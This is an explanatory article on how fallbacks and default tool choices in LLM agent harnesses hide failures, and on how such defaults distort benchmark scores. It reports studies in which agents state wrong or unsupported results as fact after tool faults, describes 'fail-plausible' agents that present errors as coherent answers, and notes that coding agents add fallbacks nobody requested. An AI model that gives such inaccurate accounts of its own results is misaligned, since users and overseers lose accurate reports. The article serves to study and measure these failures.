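# Fallbacks and default tool choices in LLM agents: how they hide failures and how to measure them

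## What a fallback is in an LLM agent, and what makes one silent

An LLM agent is a large language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until a task is done. A fallback is any path the agent takes because its first choice failed or was unusable. The agent may switch to another tool, call a cheaper model, take a preset action, or answer from what the model learned in training. Builders tend to include fallbacks because the databases and web services an agent depends on sometimes time out or return errors, and the model itself sometimes produces output that no program can act on.

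Fallbacks keep agents running, and many do it well. They also make a broken agent hard to tell apart from a working one, because both return an answer. An evaluator may credit the agent with results that came from a preset action, and an operator may see normal readings on a dashboard for weeks after the main path has stopped working.

### A refund question, step by step

For example, a shop's support agent might have four tools. `get_order` reads an order record, `issue_refund` pays money back, `search_help_pages` searches the shop's help pages, and `web_search` searches the public web. A customer asks the agent whether the refund for order 5512 has gone through.

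The program that runs the agent sends the model this message along with descriptions of the four tools. The model should call `get_order`, since the order record holds the refund status. Instead, it requests `get_refund_status`, a tool that doesn't exist, with the order number as its argument. The programmer anticipated bad tool names and added a line that sends all of them to `web_search`, so the program searches the web for "refund status order 5512" and passes the results back. The model reads these general pages about card refunds and tells the customer that refunds usually take five to ten business days to appear on a statement. The customer is satisfied, but the order record, which nobody opened, shows that the shop never issued the refund.

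The search returned results, nothing crashed, and a log of completed tool calls would contain one success. The reply was fluent and even true as a general statement.

The language model's only part in this was to write text. *How tool use works*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a structured request, called a tool call, that names a function and gives its arguments. Other code runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model replies without calling a tool.

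That surrounding code is the harness. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) assigns it many duties, including deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, when a run may stop and how the agent recovers from failures. In the refund case, the harness, not the model, chose web search. A better model might trigger the substitution less often, but the line of code would still be there. This is one reason Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and harness together.

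The primary path is what the agent does when its own choice is valid and works. In the example, that means calling `get_order` and reading the record. `web_search` served as a default tool, which is a fallback that the builder fixes in advance and that runs whatever the task is. A default action is the same thing without a tool, such as "do nothing" or "pick the first option." The trace is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results. If the harness records the model's raw output, a reader can see that the model requested `get_refund_status` but got web results. If it records only the tools that ran, the reader can't see the mismatch.

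### Defaults of this kind in real code

The example is invented, but LangChain, a widely used open-source library for building applications on language models, has a real version of the mechanism. One of its components routes each input to one of several processing chains and uses a `default_chain` for inputs that suit none of the others. If a builder sets `silent_errors` to true, the default chain also runs when the router names a destination that does not exist. The setting is off by default, and LangChain's *silent_errors* reference page still lists it in the library's `langchain-classic` package.

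In a LangChain library for the programming language Elixir, the router requires a default route, which runs when the user's prompt matches none of the others. LangChain's documentation adds that this route may also serve in some error situations. The same route can therefore handle both an ordinary request that fits no category and a router malfunction that needs repair. An older Python release of LangChain handled invalid tool names more openly. Whenever the model gave one, a special tool ran and replied with suggestions of valid names.

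*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (Iyer, 2026) tested ten models with prompts designed to provoke faulty calls. When the prompt described the tools and the harness parsed whatever JSON (a common text format for structured data) the model wrote, the models made 34 calls to nonexistent tools. When the programming interface restricted the model's output to a declared list of tools, the count fell to 3, all from the two weakest open-weight models in the group. Because the prompts were adversarial, these counts show where the error concentrates but not how common it is in everyday traffic. Most of the 322 faulty calls in the study named a real tool but failed for another reason, such as an undeclared argument or a value of the wrong type. Any of these errors can trigger a fallback.

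In the refund case, the harness detected the error. It compared the name with its list and found no match, which triggered the default, but it used that result only to choose a substitute.

### Retries, fallbacks and improvised answers

An agent can respond to a failing tool in several ways that look alike from outside, and anyone counting them needs to tell them apart. The Amazon Web Services article *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* distinguishes three responses to failure. A retry performs the failed activity again, a failover repeats it against another copy of the same service, and a fallback uses a different mechanism to achieve the same result.

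Suppose that `get_order` times out. If the harness calls it again with the same order number and gets the record, that is a retry, and the customer's answer is as good as it would have been without the timeout. If the harness reads a second, identical copy of the order database, that is failover, and the answer should be just as good. If it searches the help pages instead, that is a fallback, and the answer now comes from pages that contain nothing about order 5512. A day-old copy of the database is a borderline case. It is nominally the same service, but it behaves like a fallback when the customer asks about a refund issued this morning, because the copy doesn't include it.

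Whether a retry is worth making depends on the fault. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, built a test environment with deliberate tool faults, some transient and others persistent. A timeout or a locked database cleared on half of all retries. A denied permission never cleared, so the agent had to find another source or report that the data was unavailable. *SHIELDA* (2025), a framework for handling exceptions in agent workflows, lists a similar range of responses to an unavailable tool: retries with growing pauses, a switch to a redundant endpoint, and fallback paths such as completing part of the plan or notifying the user. Since notifying the user counts as a fallback, a fallback need not produce a substitute answer.

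The harness can also run a fallback without involving the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a pattern in which the harness tries an API, then scrapes the web page, then reads a cached copy. In this pattern the model "need not be aware of the fallback logic," which keeps its task simple. But if a price came from last week's cache and nothing in the model's input indicates that, the model has no basis for warning the user. If the model instead receives the error and picks another tool, the trace shows both the error and the switch.

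An improvised answer is different because nobody designed it. The tool returns an error, an empty result or a fragment, and the model writes an answer anyway. In one run that Kaynar and colleagues describe, the agent had to report total revenue, but a truncated read gave it only half the rows. It added those up and reported 32,000 as the total across all rows, when the correct figure was 48,750. No fallback ran because the harness detected no tool failure.

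Kaynar and colleagues count such an answer as a fabrication, which they define as an answer that states a wrong or unsupported result as fact. They found fabrications in 6 to 26 percent of the runs with a planted fault, depending on the model. A run is an honest failure if the agent reports that it could not obtain the result or gives none.

A fallback can be hard to distinguish from improvisation when a model answers from memory. If the builder instructed the model to use its own knowledge whenever search returns nothing, the answer is a fallback, and a reviewer can find the instruction in the code or the prompt. If the model does this without such an instruction, it is improvising, and a reviewer can find that only in the traces.

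### Silent and loud failure

A failure is loud when someone is alerted to it. The refund failure could easily have been loud. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* advises returning a result with an error flag and a message to the model when a call fails. If the request was invalid, Claude will usually retry two or three times with corrections before it apologizes to the user. Telling the model that `get_refund_status` does not exist, and listing the four valid names, would probably have led it to call `get_order` on its next turn. If the order database had also been down, the customer would have received an apology. That is a worse experience than a confident reply about business days, but the customer would know that the question was still open.

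A failure is silent when no error, log alert or message brings it to anyone's attention. Many silent failures still leave a record. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of one personal-assistant agent in daily use, counts a failure as silent if its error signal never reaches a human in a form that person can act on. A logged failure can therefore still be silent. Wu reports a component that ran in a fallback mode for five days while nobody read the log line reporting it.

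Fallbacks can still be useful. AWS's *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* lists the absence of any fallback path as an anti-pattern, because the agent must then return an error or halt. For example, a support agent might read last night's copy of the orders when the live database is down. If a customer asks which address she gave last week, answering from the copy is better than refusing to answer.

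The copy causes trouble when nobody knows it is in use. The customer who asks about this morning's refund hears that there isn't one and can't tell that the information is a day old. The engineers see customers getting answers, so they have no reason to check the database. If someone is testing a new model that week, its score will partly depend on the copy. The fallback does the same thing here as it did for the customer with the address question. The reply doesn't mention that the information comes from a copy, and the engineers get no alert.

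Amazon's own engineers are stricter in *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. They almost never use fallbacks for critical failures, partly because fallback code runs so rarely that a bug in it can go unnoticed for months or years, until an outage triggers it. They would rather make the main path more reliable, or return the error and let the calling program handle it. Returning the error is less attractive for an agent whose caller is a customer in a chat window, which may explain some of the difference between the two documents. Both documents treat monitoring as necessary, though. The agent guidance calls for real-time monitoring of each tool's success rate, and AWS describes alarms that go off when even plain retries become frequent.

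### Gray failure

Engineers of large computer systems ran into this problem well before language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. In many of them, a component had degraded badly enough to hurt its users, but the failure-detection software kept reporting that it was fine. Fault-tolerant designs usually don't account for this, because they assume that a component either works or has stopped.

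Their simplest example involves heartbeats, the periodic signals a machine sends to show that it is running. If the module that handles requests hangs but the module that sends heartbeats does not, a detector that relies on heartbeats will report that the system is healthy even though no client can get through. In one type of Azure incident, virtual machines had severe network problems, caused for example by a driver bug. The program managing them did not detect the problems, because their heartbeats traveled through a local program on the host and never used the broken network path. Recovery began only when a user reported the problem.

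The paper turns this into a definition. A *system* provides a service, and an *app*, which may be a program or a person, uses it. Inside the system, an *observer* gathers information about the system's health and a *reactor* makes repairs on the basis of what the observer finds. The system experiences gray failure when at least one app observes that it is unhealthy while the observer observes that it is healthy. Huang and colleagues call this mismatch differential observability. It does damage because the reactor depends on the observer, so no repair begins. The two viewpoints give four combinations:

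| | Observer finds the system healthy | Observer finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| **App finds the system healthy** | No failure, or a latent one | Early warning; repair can start before users suffer |
| **App finds a fault** | Gray failure | Recognized failure, such as a crash |

In the support agent's case, the customer plays the role of the app, and the observer is whatever monitoring counts completed tool calls and delivered replies. The complication is that neither the monitoring nor the customer detects a problem on the day of the conversation, so the agent starts in the top left cell, with healthy systems. It moves to gray failure perhaps two weeks later, when the customer checks a bank statement. Users in the Azure incidents had a dead connection to complain about, whereas a plausible answer delays the complaint or prevents it.

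Wu argues that this makes agents a harder case than cloud infrastructure. In a gray failure, the detector lacks a signal, whereas an agent can turn an internal error into a coherent false statement and give it to the user. Wu calls this behavior "fail-plausible." The refund reply is a mild example because each of its sentences is true.

Huang and colleagues also considered masking, which means building systems that tolerate faulty components without identifying them. They objected that nobody replaces a component whose failure stays hidden, so failed components accumulate until there are more than the system can tolerate. The same objection applies to a chain of fallbacks in an agent. Suppose an agent looks up prices through an API, then by scraping a web page, then from a cache. The API key expires in March, and the scraper takes over. A redesign of the page breaks the scraper in May, and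 the cache takes over. The agent keeps answering questions throughout, so both faults are still unfixed when customers complain about old prices.

### Fallback intents in earlier dialogue systems

Chatbot platforms handled this in a more orderly way. In Google's Dialogflow, a developer defines *intents*, or categories of user request such as booking a room, and supplies sample phrases for each. Google Cloud's *Default intents* explains that the platform also creates a default fallback intent, which applies when the user's input matches none of the others. It comes with stock replies such as "I didn't get that." Developers can rewrite these replies, but Google Cloud advises that they should still tell users the system did not recognize their input.

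The platforms routinely counted these events. The console in Google Cloud's *Analytics* ranks the stages of a conversation by no-match rate, the percentage of turns in which the system found no matching intent, and computes its statistics hourly. AWS's *AnalyticsUtteranceMetricResult* includes counts of both "Missed" and "Detected" utterances for Lex, Amazon's chatbot service. A no-match rate is an early form of the fallback rate that an agent's operator would want to know, which is the share of decisions or tasks in which a fallback produced the result.

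These counts also missed some failures, presumably, since an utterance matched to the wrong intent would have been recorded as detected. But when the fallback did run, the user got a message that was clearly not an answer, and the operator could count the failure. The support agent, with `web_search` as its default tool, instead gave the customer a paragraph about business days, and its operator saw only another successful search.

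## Finding every fallback in an agent

The first step in counting an agent's fallbacks is to list them. The simplest way is to follow one request through the harness, from the model's first output to the reply the user reads, checking at each incoming result what the code does if that result is missing, unreadable or rejected. Each fallback becomes a row in an inventory that records what triggers it, what replaces the result, and what trace the switch leaves.

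Much of an agent's fallback behavior is not covered by any design document. TianPan.co's *The Agent Degraded-Mode Spec Is the Document You Didn't Write*, an essay on an engineering blog, locates it in the error-handling code of individual tool wrappers (the small functions that connect an agent to each outside service), in timeouts inherited from web libraries, and in copied retry counts. If five engineers wrote the wrappers, the agent may react to the same outage in five different ways. The essay has no data on how common this is, but it gives a good reason to read the code instead of asking the team. The prompts need reading too, since they may include an instruction to answer from memory when a search finds nothing. Coding agents also write fallbacks that nobody requested, so recent changes are worth reviewing again.

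### Output parsing and repair

The harness first has to turn the model's text into something it can run. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) describes an agent that decides how to restore power after an outage. At each step, code lists the actions possible in the grid's current state, such as repairing a line or reconnecting a load. One model call drafts four to six plans from a shortlist of these actions, code simulates each plan, and another model call picks one by its index. The harness carries out that plan's first action, then repeats the process.

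The fallback runs if a model call fails, returns no text, returns invalid JSON, gives an index that matches no plan, or names an action that isn't on the list. When the pick is unusable, the harness takes the plan with the highest value of this formula:

score = λ₁ × weighted load restored + λ₂ × critical loads restored − λ₃ × voltage violations − λ₄ × line-loading violations

The operator sets the formula's four λ weights. The prompt that has the model pick a plan asks for nearly the same qualities as the formula, namely feasibility, more critical loads and more weighted load. A plan picked by the formula would therefore look much like one picked by the model. Another model call explains the choice to the operator, but its listed inputs don't include whether the model or the formula picked the plan.

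Few papers report how often the fallback ran. Chowdhury and Li report it only for the largest of their three test networks, which has 118 connection points. Every model reply on that network was valid and the fallback never ran, so the result came from the primary path.

Asking the model again is a milder repair. In an example from LangChain's *handle parsing errors*, a user wants a reminder to renew some ads, and the model's first tool call uses a value that isn't allowed. The harness prompts the model to try again with an allowed value, and the second call works. The user is told only that the agent has set a reminder, so the failed call appears only in the trace.

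A fallback that returns an empty value is harder to notice. OpenAI's *ツール* ("Tools"), the Japanese guide to the company's Agents SDK library for building agents, includes a sample function for when one agent calls another as a tool. The function searches the inner agent's outputs for JSON and returns an empty object, `{}`, if it finds none. The outer agent receives valid JSON either way, so it can't tell whether the inner agent found nothing or never produced a readable result.

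### Tool names and arguments

After the harness parses a tool call, it checks the tool's name and arguments. Frameworks differ considerably in how they handle a failed check, and a builder who never changes the settings gets the framework's default.

In OpenAI's SDK, a call to an unregistered tool has raised an exception that ends the run and loses the earlier work. The data platform Narrative also ends the run. According to Narrative's *unknown tool alias*, it records the error type `AgentLoopUnknownToolAlias`, and a common cause is a prompt that mentions a tool nobody registered for that run. Defaulting to a tool such as `web_search` would hide that mistake, which is the builder's and would not be fixed by a better model. Older LangChain releases handled invalid names by running a special tool called `invalid_tool`. The run continued, and the tool's distinct name let anyone with the log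 count how often the model got a name wrong.

A tool can also fail while it runs. LangChain's *ToolNode* documents the component that executes tools in LangGraph, its library for agent workflows. By default, this component returns invalid arguments to the model with a description of the error, but re-raises any exception from the tool itself. OpenAI's library turns both exceptions and timeouts into messages to the model by default. A database crash can therefore stop an agent built with LangGraph but leave one built with OpenAI's library running with an error message in its history.

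Builders can change both defaults, and those changes belong in the inventory too. For example, OpenAI's guide includes a custom error handler for a tool that looks up user profiles. When the tool can't retrieve a profile, it raises an exception that includes the user ID. The handler prints the exception to the console but sends the model a different message, which says that an internal server error occurred and to try again later. If the ID was wrong, that message misleads the model about why the call failed.

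*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes a plugin in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error. The paper's October 2026 survey of similar error handlers, including those from LangChain, OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude Code, found no controlled evaluation of any of them.

When an error is returned to the model, the inventory should record that the next step depends on the model. Woo and colleagues tested how open models respond to a temporary error, when the right response is to repeat the same call. With the error left in the tool result, where frameworks normally put it, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37 percent of cases, and one of those five never did. For those five models, a row that reads "error returned to model, model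 retries" would be wrong most of the time.

Configuration files can contain defaults too. In Microsoft's Azure service for agents, a builder can attach settings to each tool by name and use `*` to set defaults for the rest. According to Microsoft's *Get an agent*, the service silently ignores unknown tool names in these settings. If a builder misspells `get_order`, the tool will presumably run under the `*` settings, and no error will point to the typo.

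Evaluators also face this problem, because testing frameworks handle tool errors by default. The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Tools*, a guide to its evaluation framework Inspect, shows how to bypass that handling. The tool's code catches a timeout and raises a different error, which makes the whole test sample fail. Evaluators can use this to count the samples where the test environment broke separately from those the agent got wrong.

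### Routing among tools and agents

Larger systems have a router that decides which agent or tool should handle a request, and the router needs a rule for requests it can't assign. *AgentGate* (Cheng, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built around small models that run on a user's own device. It routes requests to agents for services such as food delivery, taxis and flight booking.

AgentGate works in two stages. In the first, the model chooses one of four actions: call one agent, plan a sequence of several, answer directly, or escalate because the request is sensitive or unauthorized. In the second, it fills in which agent to call and with what arguments. A fixed rule then adjusts the first choice, taking the first line that applies:

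| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| The request contains sensitive or unauthorized content | Escalate |
| The request contains words such as "first" or "then," and there are at least two candidates | Plan a sequence |
| The first stage failed, and there is at least one candidate | Call one agent |
| The first stage failed, and there are no candidates | Answer directly |
| None of the above | Keep the model's choice |

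The third and fourth lines are default actions in the ordinary sense. The first two can replace a valid choice by the model, so searching the code only for error handling would miss them. The phrase "Book me a taxi, then" might be enough to trigger the second line.

The second stage has fallbacks as well. If the model names no valid agent, the harness counts how many words of the request appear in each candidate's description, adds weight for a hand-written list of hint words, and picks the candidate with the highest score. For example, the request "cancel my table for Friday" can go to an agent whose description includes the word "table," even if that agent can only make bookings. The formula sets no minimum score, so the harness always picks a candidate. If arguments are missing, the harness uses simple pattern matching to extract values such as times and places from the request.

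AgentGate's final output contains the action, the agent, the arguments, any plan and a short rationale, but no field showing whether the model or a rule chose them. The rationale comes from the model's first stage, so after a substitution it may justify an action that the harness has already discarded. The confidence score has the same defect, because the harness computes it from the model's original ratings even after the word count has replaced the agent the model chose.

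Cheng and colleagues also tested a router made only of rules like these. It picked the right action for 74 percent of 400 test requests, compared with 94 percent for AgentGate using Qwen2.5-7B, the model they judged the best balanced. The rules-only router correctly escalated none of the sensitive requests. A router whose model had stopped working could therefore look passable on ordinary traffic but fail on the requests where a mistake does the most harm.

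The same applies to systems in which a model chooses which agent acts next. If the model names an agent that isn't in the group, the code still has to select one, and the line that does so belongs in the inventory.

### Tool wrappers and APIs

Some frameworks have the builder declare fallbacks explicitly. IBM's *Handling errors* describes agent workflows in which each step can be configured to respond to an error by retrying, showing the user a message, or redirecting to another path. An auditor can find all of these settings by searching for the class name `NodeErrorHandlerConfig`.

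A TianPan.co essay lists five common ways that hand-written wrappers react to a failed service: returning an empty value, retrying without limit, returning a partial result with an error field that the prompt never explains, refusing in general terms, and serving old data from a cache. The essay also recommends naming triggers precisely. "The tool failed" is too vague, because a rate limit, a timeout and a successful but empty response need different handling.

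A wrapper can also lose information when nothing has failed. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited this kind of loss in ToolUniverse, a platform that connects agents to scientific databases. The audit looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or altered results, with no warning to the agent or the user.

Their method works for other agents too. For each database, they gathered the documentation, API reference, release notes and reported bugs, and had a coding agent look for places where the website, the API and the wrapper differed. They turned each difference into a test question with a specific input, such as a particular protein record. They never asked the agent under test to check whether its data was complete, because that would have tested its ability to diagnose a fault instead of its normal behavior. After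 a failure, they ran four more questions about the same fault, with different inputs where possible.

Two of the authors then rechecked 198 test cases across 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. None of the 91 was a case where the agent received usable data and didn't use it, though it sometimes misread what it received. The audit can't give a failure rate, because Singh and colleagues tested places where the documents already suggested problems. It does show that the API and wrapper should be checked before the model's reasoning.

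An example from KEGG, a database of genes and the biochemical processes they carry out, shows how such a gap spreads. KEGG groups genes into modules, and an organism has a complete module if it has at least one of the alternative genes for every step. A module written as "(A,B) (C,D)" requires A or B, and also C or D. An organism with A and C has the complete module, but one with only A and B lacks the second step.

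The KEGG API has no function that works this out, so the agent could only retrieve the definition and interpret the notation itself. It correctly read the commas as "or" but concluded that a missing gene within a group never affects whether the module is complete, which is false when every alternative in the group is missing. Every call had succeeded, and the user received a wrong statement about biology with no sign that the model had worked it out itself. Singh and colleagues classify this as a misinterpretation by the agent. An inventory should also record the missing function, because the model would not have needed to interpret the notation if the API had returned the answer.

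Limits on the number of results are easier to find. In the audit's example, a search of EMDB, an archive of more than 61,000 molecular structure entries, returns at most 1,000, which the agent can then present as the full set. No fallback has run, but the limit is worth adding as a row because nothing in the trace shows that results are missing. An auditor can find such limits by comparing the raw API response, the wrapper's output and the agent's answer for the same question. Singh and colleagues observed that their agent usually reported loud failures, such as an unavailable API, but often did not mention possible truncation.

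### The model that serves the request

Harnesses often switch to another model when the first one is overloaded, too slow or has low confidence. In AgentGate, each of the two stages produces a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the lower score falls below a threshold, a larger model in the cloud repeats the whole decision.

Cheng and colleagues ran 50 requests with a setting that triggered this switch aggressively. The systems built on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B got identical scores on all six measures, including 94 percent for choosing the right agent. On the earlier test of 400 requests, Mistral-7B without the cloud model had chosen the right agent only 24 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that its score on the 50 requests was in effect the cloud model's. Qwen2.5-7B, the best small model, chose the right action for all 50 requests on its own but got one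 wrong with the cloud model.

Storing each output with the name of the model that produced it helps reveal when a different model was substituted. A configuration file shows only which model the builder intended to use. A provider may also substitute a model on its own servers, which searching the harness code won't reveal.

### The final answer

The last group of fallbacks runs when the agent has used up its attempts and the harness still has to return something. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to handle this on math problems. A small model writes a solution one step at a time, and a second model, the verifier, scores each proposed step. Under the strict setting, the harness keeps a step only if it scores at least 0.99, and otherwise asks for another, up to 32 times. If one proposal in twenty passes, the harness needs 20 tries on average and will use up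 all 32 without a pass about 19 percent of the time.

At that point the harness can do one of four things:

- stop and return a set answer such as "I don't know"
- continue with the best of the rejected steps
- backtrack, which means discarding the previous step and redoing it
- restart the whole solution

Backtracking gave more accurate answers than restarting and cost less. Stopping cost even less, as did continuing with the best rejected step, but both were less accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stopping because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, even though a wrong answer is worse for a user who acts on it.

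Backtracking and restarting are forms of retry, and stopping is a visible failure. Continuing with a step the verifier rejected is the option most likely to escape notice, because the finished solution looks like any other. A similar choice arises when an agent reaches its turn limit. The harness may report that the agent ran out of turns, or it may ask the model for its best answer from its work so far. The second option produces a normal-looking reply even though the agent never finished working on the question.

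### The support agent's inventory

The table applies the procedure to the shop's support agent from the refund example, assuming several people have worked on its code for a year. The `issue_refund` row needs the most care. Woo and colleagues point out that a timeout doesn't prove the operation failed, so a second attempt could pay the customer twice.

| Layer | Trigger | What replaces the result | Trace it leaves |
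|---|---|---|---|
| Output parsing | The tool call is not valid JSON | The model tries again twice, then the harness sends a stock apology | All attempts, if the harness keeps raw outputs |
| Tool name | The model requests a tool that doesn't exist | `web_search` runs on the words of the request | A successful `web_search`; the requested name only in the raw output |
| Arguments | The order number is missing | The first number in the customer's message | The number, but not where it came from |
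| Routing | The message fits neither "orders" nor "refunds" | A general-help prompt that offers only `search_help_pages` | The chosen route, without the reason |
| Tool wrapper | `get_order` times out | Last night's copy of the order | A successful `get_order`; a warning in the wrapper's own log |
| Tool wrapper | `get_order` finds no such order | An empty record | A successful `get_order` with empty fields |
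| Tool wrapper | `issue_refund` times out | A second attempt | Two calls, and possibly two payments |
| API | More than ten help pages match a search | The first ten pages | None |
| Model | The main model is overloaded | A cheaper model | The model's name, if the harness stores it with each reply |
| Final answer | `web_search` returns nothing | An answer from the model's memory, as the prompt instructs | An empty search result, then an ordinary reply |
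| Final answer | The agent reaches its limit of eight turns | The model's best answer so far | A turn count of eight |

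## How a default hides errors in a score

Most benchmarks award a point for a correct result whether the agent or a default produced it. If the default is right fairly often, it recovers many of the points that a failing agent loses, so the score falls much less than the agent's own performance does.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the fallback decides a share f of the tasks. The primary path succeeds on a share p of the tasks it handles, and the default succeeds on a share d of the tasks it handles. Then

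score = (1 − f)p + fd

The first term is what the agent earned by its own choices, and the second is what the default earned. Now something breaks and the fallback rate rises by Δ. The agent no longer handles those tasks, so its own successes fall by pΔ. The default takes them over and gets dΔ of them right, so the score falls by only (p − d)Δ. Dividing the second loss by the first gives the share of the damage that shows up in the score:

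visible share = (p − d)Δ / pΔ = 1 − d/p

For example, take an agent with p = 0.85 and a default with d = 0.60.

| Fallback rate | Score | Solved by the agent's own choice | Solved by the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 12% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 42.5% | 30% |
| 100% | 60% | 0% | 60% |

If a bad update raises the fallback rate from 20 to 50 percent, the score drops by 7.5 points while the agent's own successes drop by 25.5, so the score reflects only 29 percent of the loss. On a small test, an evaluator could reasonably attribute the 7.5-point drop to chance, because the standard error of the difference between two separate samples of 100 tasks is about 6 points. The drop in the agent's own successes, from 68 to 42.5 percent, would be nearly four standard errors, but an evaluator could see it only by counting the fallbacks. The agent in the last row scores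 60 percent even though its model never produces anything usable.

The score shows the whole loss when d = 0 and none of it when d = p. If d > p, the score rises as the agent fails more often.

This assumes that p and d stay constant as f changes, which is plausible when the fault affects tasks at random, as an expired API key would, but less so when the model fails mainly on hard tasks. Suppose the agent would have solved only half of the tasks that move to the default, and the default still solves 60 percent of them. The agent's own successes then fall by 15 points, the default adds 18, and the score rises by 3. The change in score depends on the success rates on the tasks that move, which can differ a lot from the averages over all tasks.

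### A pipeline that approved by default

*Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a default hid errors in the score in several ways at once. At a large Chinese logistics carrier, auditors approve or reject appeals over who is liable for damaged shipments. The system reads each case's records and recommends a decision. The auditors still decide every case, and their decisions serve as the correct answers for measuring accuracy.

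The deployed version is a 1,193-line Python program that applies its rules in a fixed order and stops at the first one that produces a decision. A default near the end approves any case where the evidence is inconclusive. A gate after that default sends undecided cases to a language model.

No case reached the gate, because the default decided everything that the earlier rules left open. The system's documentation put model use at under 1 percent of cases, but that figure dated from an earlier version, before someone moved the default ahead of the gate. Zha and colleagues found that the real figure was zero by checking the reason attached to every decision in three test sets. Every reason matched a template written into the rules.

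They also calculated what a system that approves everything would score, which is the fallback-only score for this pipeline.

| Test set | Cases | Approve everything | Deployed rules | Rejection F1 of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training benchmark | 993 | 74.6% | 79.6% | 0.50 |
| Held-out cases | 1,462 | 76.6% | 77.3% | 0.38 |
| Most recent week | 894 | 74.6% | 76.8% | 0.43 |

The rules are 5 points more accurate than a line of code that approves everything when both are tested on the benchmark that the rules' author used to develop them. On the held-out cases, the rules lead by only 0.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy on those cases runs from 75.3 to 79.3 percent, which includes the score for approving everything, so accuracy alone barely distinguishes the rules from that one line of code.

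The last column gives the F1 score for rejections, which shows errors that accuracy misses. Precision is the share of the system's rejections that the auditors agreed with, and recall is the share of the auditors' rejections that the system also made. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. On the training benchmark, the rules have a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.39, which gives an F1 of 0.50. A system that approves every case gets an F1 of 0.

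The rules find some of the cases that matter but miss 61 percent of them. The default errs toward approval, although a comment in the source code recommends erring toward rejection because a reviewer can reopen a rejected case but can't undo an approval.

The gap between accuracy and F1 comes from a skewed base rate, meaning that one answer is correct far more often than the other. When auditors approve three cases in four, a default that approves has a d of about 0.75 without any skill. On a separate set of 139 cases, approving everything scored 77.0 percent, more than the deployed rules' 74.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6, working from a written version of the refined rules, scored 77.2 percent on the same set, almost the same as approving everything, but it caught 90 percent of the rejections.

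*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a rubric for spotting this problem in advance. It rates a benchmark's exposure to guessing from 0 to 3. The rating is at least 2 if uninformed guessing would pass at least 10 percent of the tasks. Any yes-or-no decision exceeds that threshold, and by a wider margin when one answer is correct more often than the other.

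### The test that tested nothing

Many builders pair rules with a language model, hoping it will handle unusual cases. To test whether this helps, Zha and colleagues removed the default approval so that undecided cases went to the gate, where Claude Opus 4.6 judged them. In the first run, accuracy on the training benchmark hardly changed, so removing the default looked harmless.

The model had not judged any cases, because every call to it failed with HTTP 502, a gateway error. The company's network settings sent every request through a proxy, and the internal model server didn't accept proxied traffic. The code caught each error and approved the case, so both conditions in the experiment used default approval.

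The benchmark script didn't log model calls, but each failed call left a distinct reason string, "default-pass." Counting these strings showed that 13.5 percent of the cases had gone to the model and that none had returned an answer.

Once the researchers bypassed the proxy, accuracy fell on all three sets:

| Test set | Cases sent to the model | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training benchmark | 13.3% | −1.0 points |
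| Held-out cases | 15.6% | −2.9 points |
| Most recent week | 19.7% | −4.3 points |

By the formula, dividing each loss by the share of cases that moved gives how much better the default did on those cases, which was about 8, 19 and 22 points. Because d was larger than p, the broken gate scored higher than the working one.

This is evidence in favor of defaults. The model tended to reject cases, though auditors approve about three-quarters of them, while 22 days of daily corrections had fitted the rules and their default to the carrier's actual traffic. Zha and colleagues attribute the whole loss to false rejections. Their counts support this on the first two sets, where false rejections rose from 44 to 59 and from 59 to 140. On the third set, false rejections rose only from 86 to 96 but there were about 38 additional errors, so at least one of the reported figures is probably wrong. The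 comparison also uses accuracy, which gives a misleadingly high score to a system that approves everything.

Zha and colleagues limit the finding to tasks like this one. On the 139-case set, which had a different mix of disputes, Opus with no rules scored 82.7 percent and the pipeline scored 74.1 percent. Of the 23 rejections that the pipeline missed there, 19 came from a single branch that approves when the packaging appears intact. A default that suits one mix of cases can do badly on another, so an estimate of d applies only to the mix it came from.

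The correct answers may be biased toward the default because auditors see the system's recommendation before they decide. If the recommendation sways some of them toward approval, those approvals count as correct. Zha and colleagues can't say how much this raises their figures. They recommend a study in which auditors decide without seeing the recommendation.

### Scorers that fill in an answer

Evaluation code also has defaults. A scorer has to find the answer in the model's output, and it needs a rule for outputs where it can't find one. The same formula applies, where f is the share of these outputs and d is the average credit they receive.

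Some well-known benchmarks pick an option at random when they find no valid answer in a model's response. *MMMU* (2023), a test of questions with images from many academic fields, does this for its multiple-choice questions. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, does it after searching for two text patterns, such as "answer is (C)," and finding neither. Other scorers mark the response wrong or leave the question out. Leaving it out has the same effect on the score as a default that is right exactly as often as the model is on the remaining questions, so the score hides the entire loss from responses without a valid answer.

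| What happens to an unreadable answer | Average credit (d) | Visible share if p = 0.85 | Visible share if p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked wrong | 0 | 100% | 100% |
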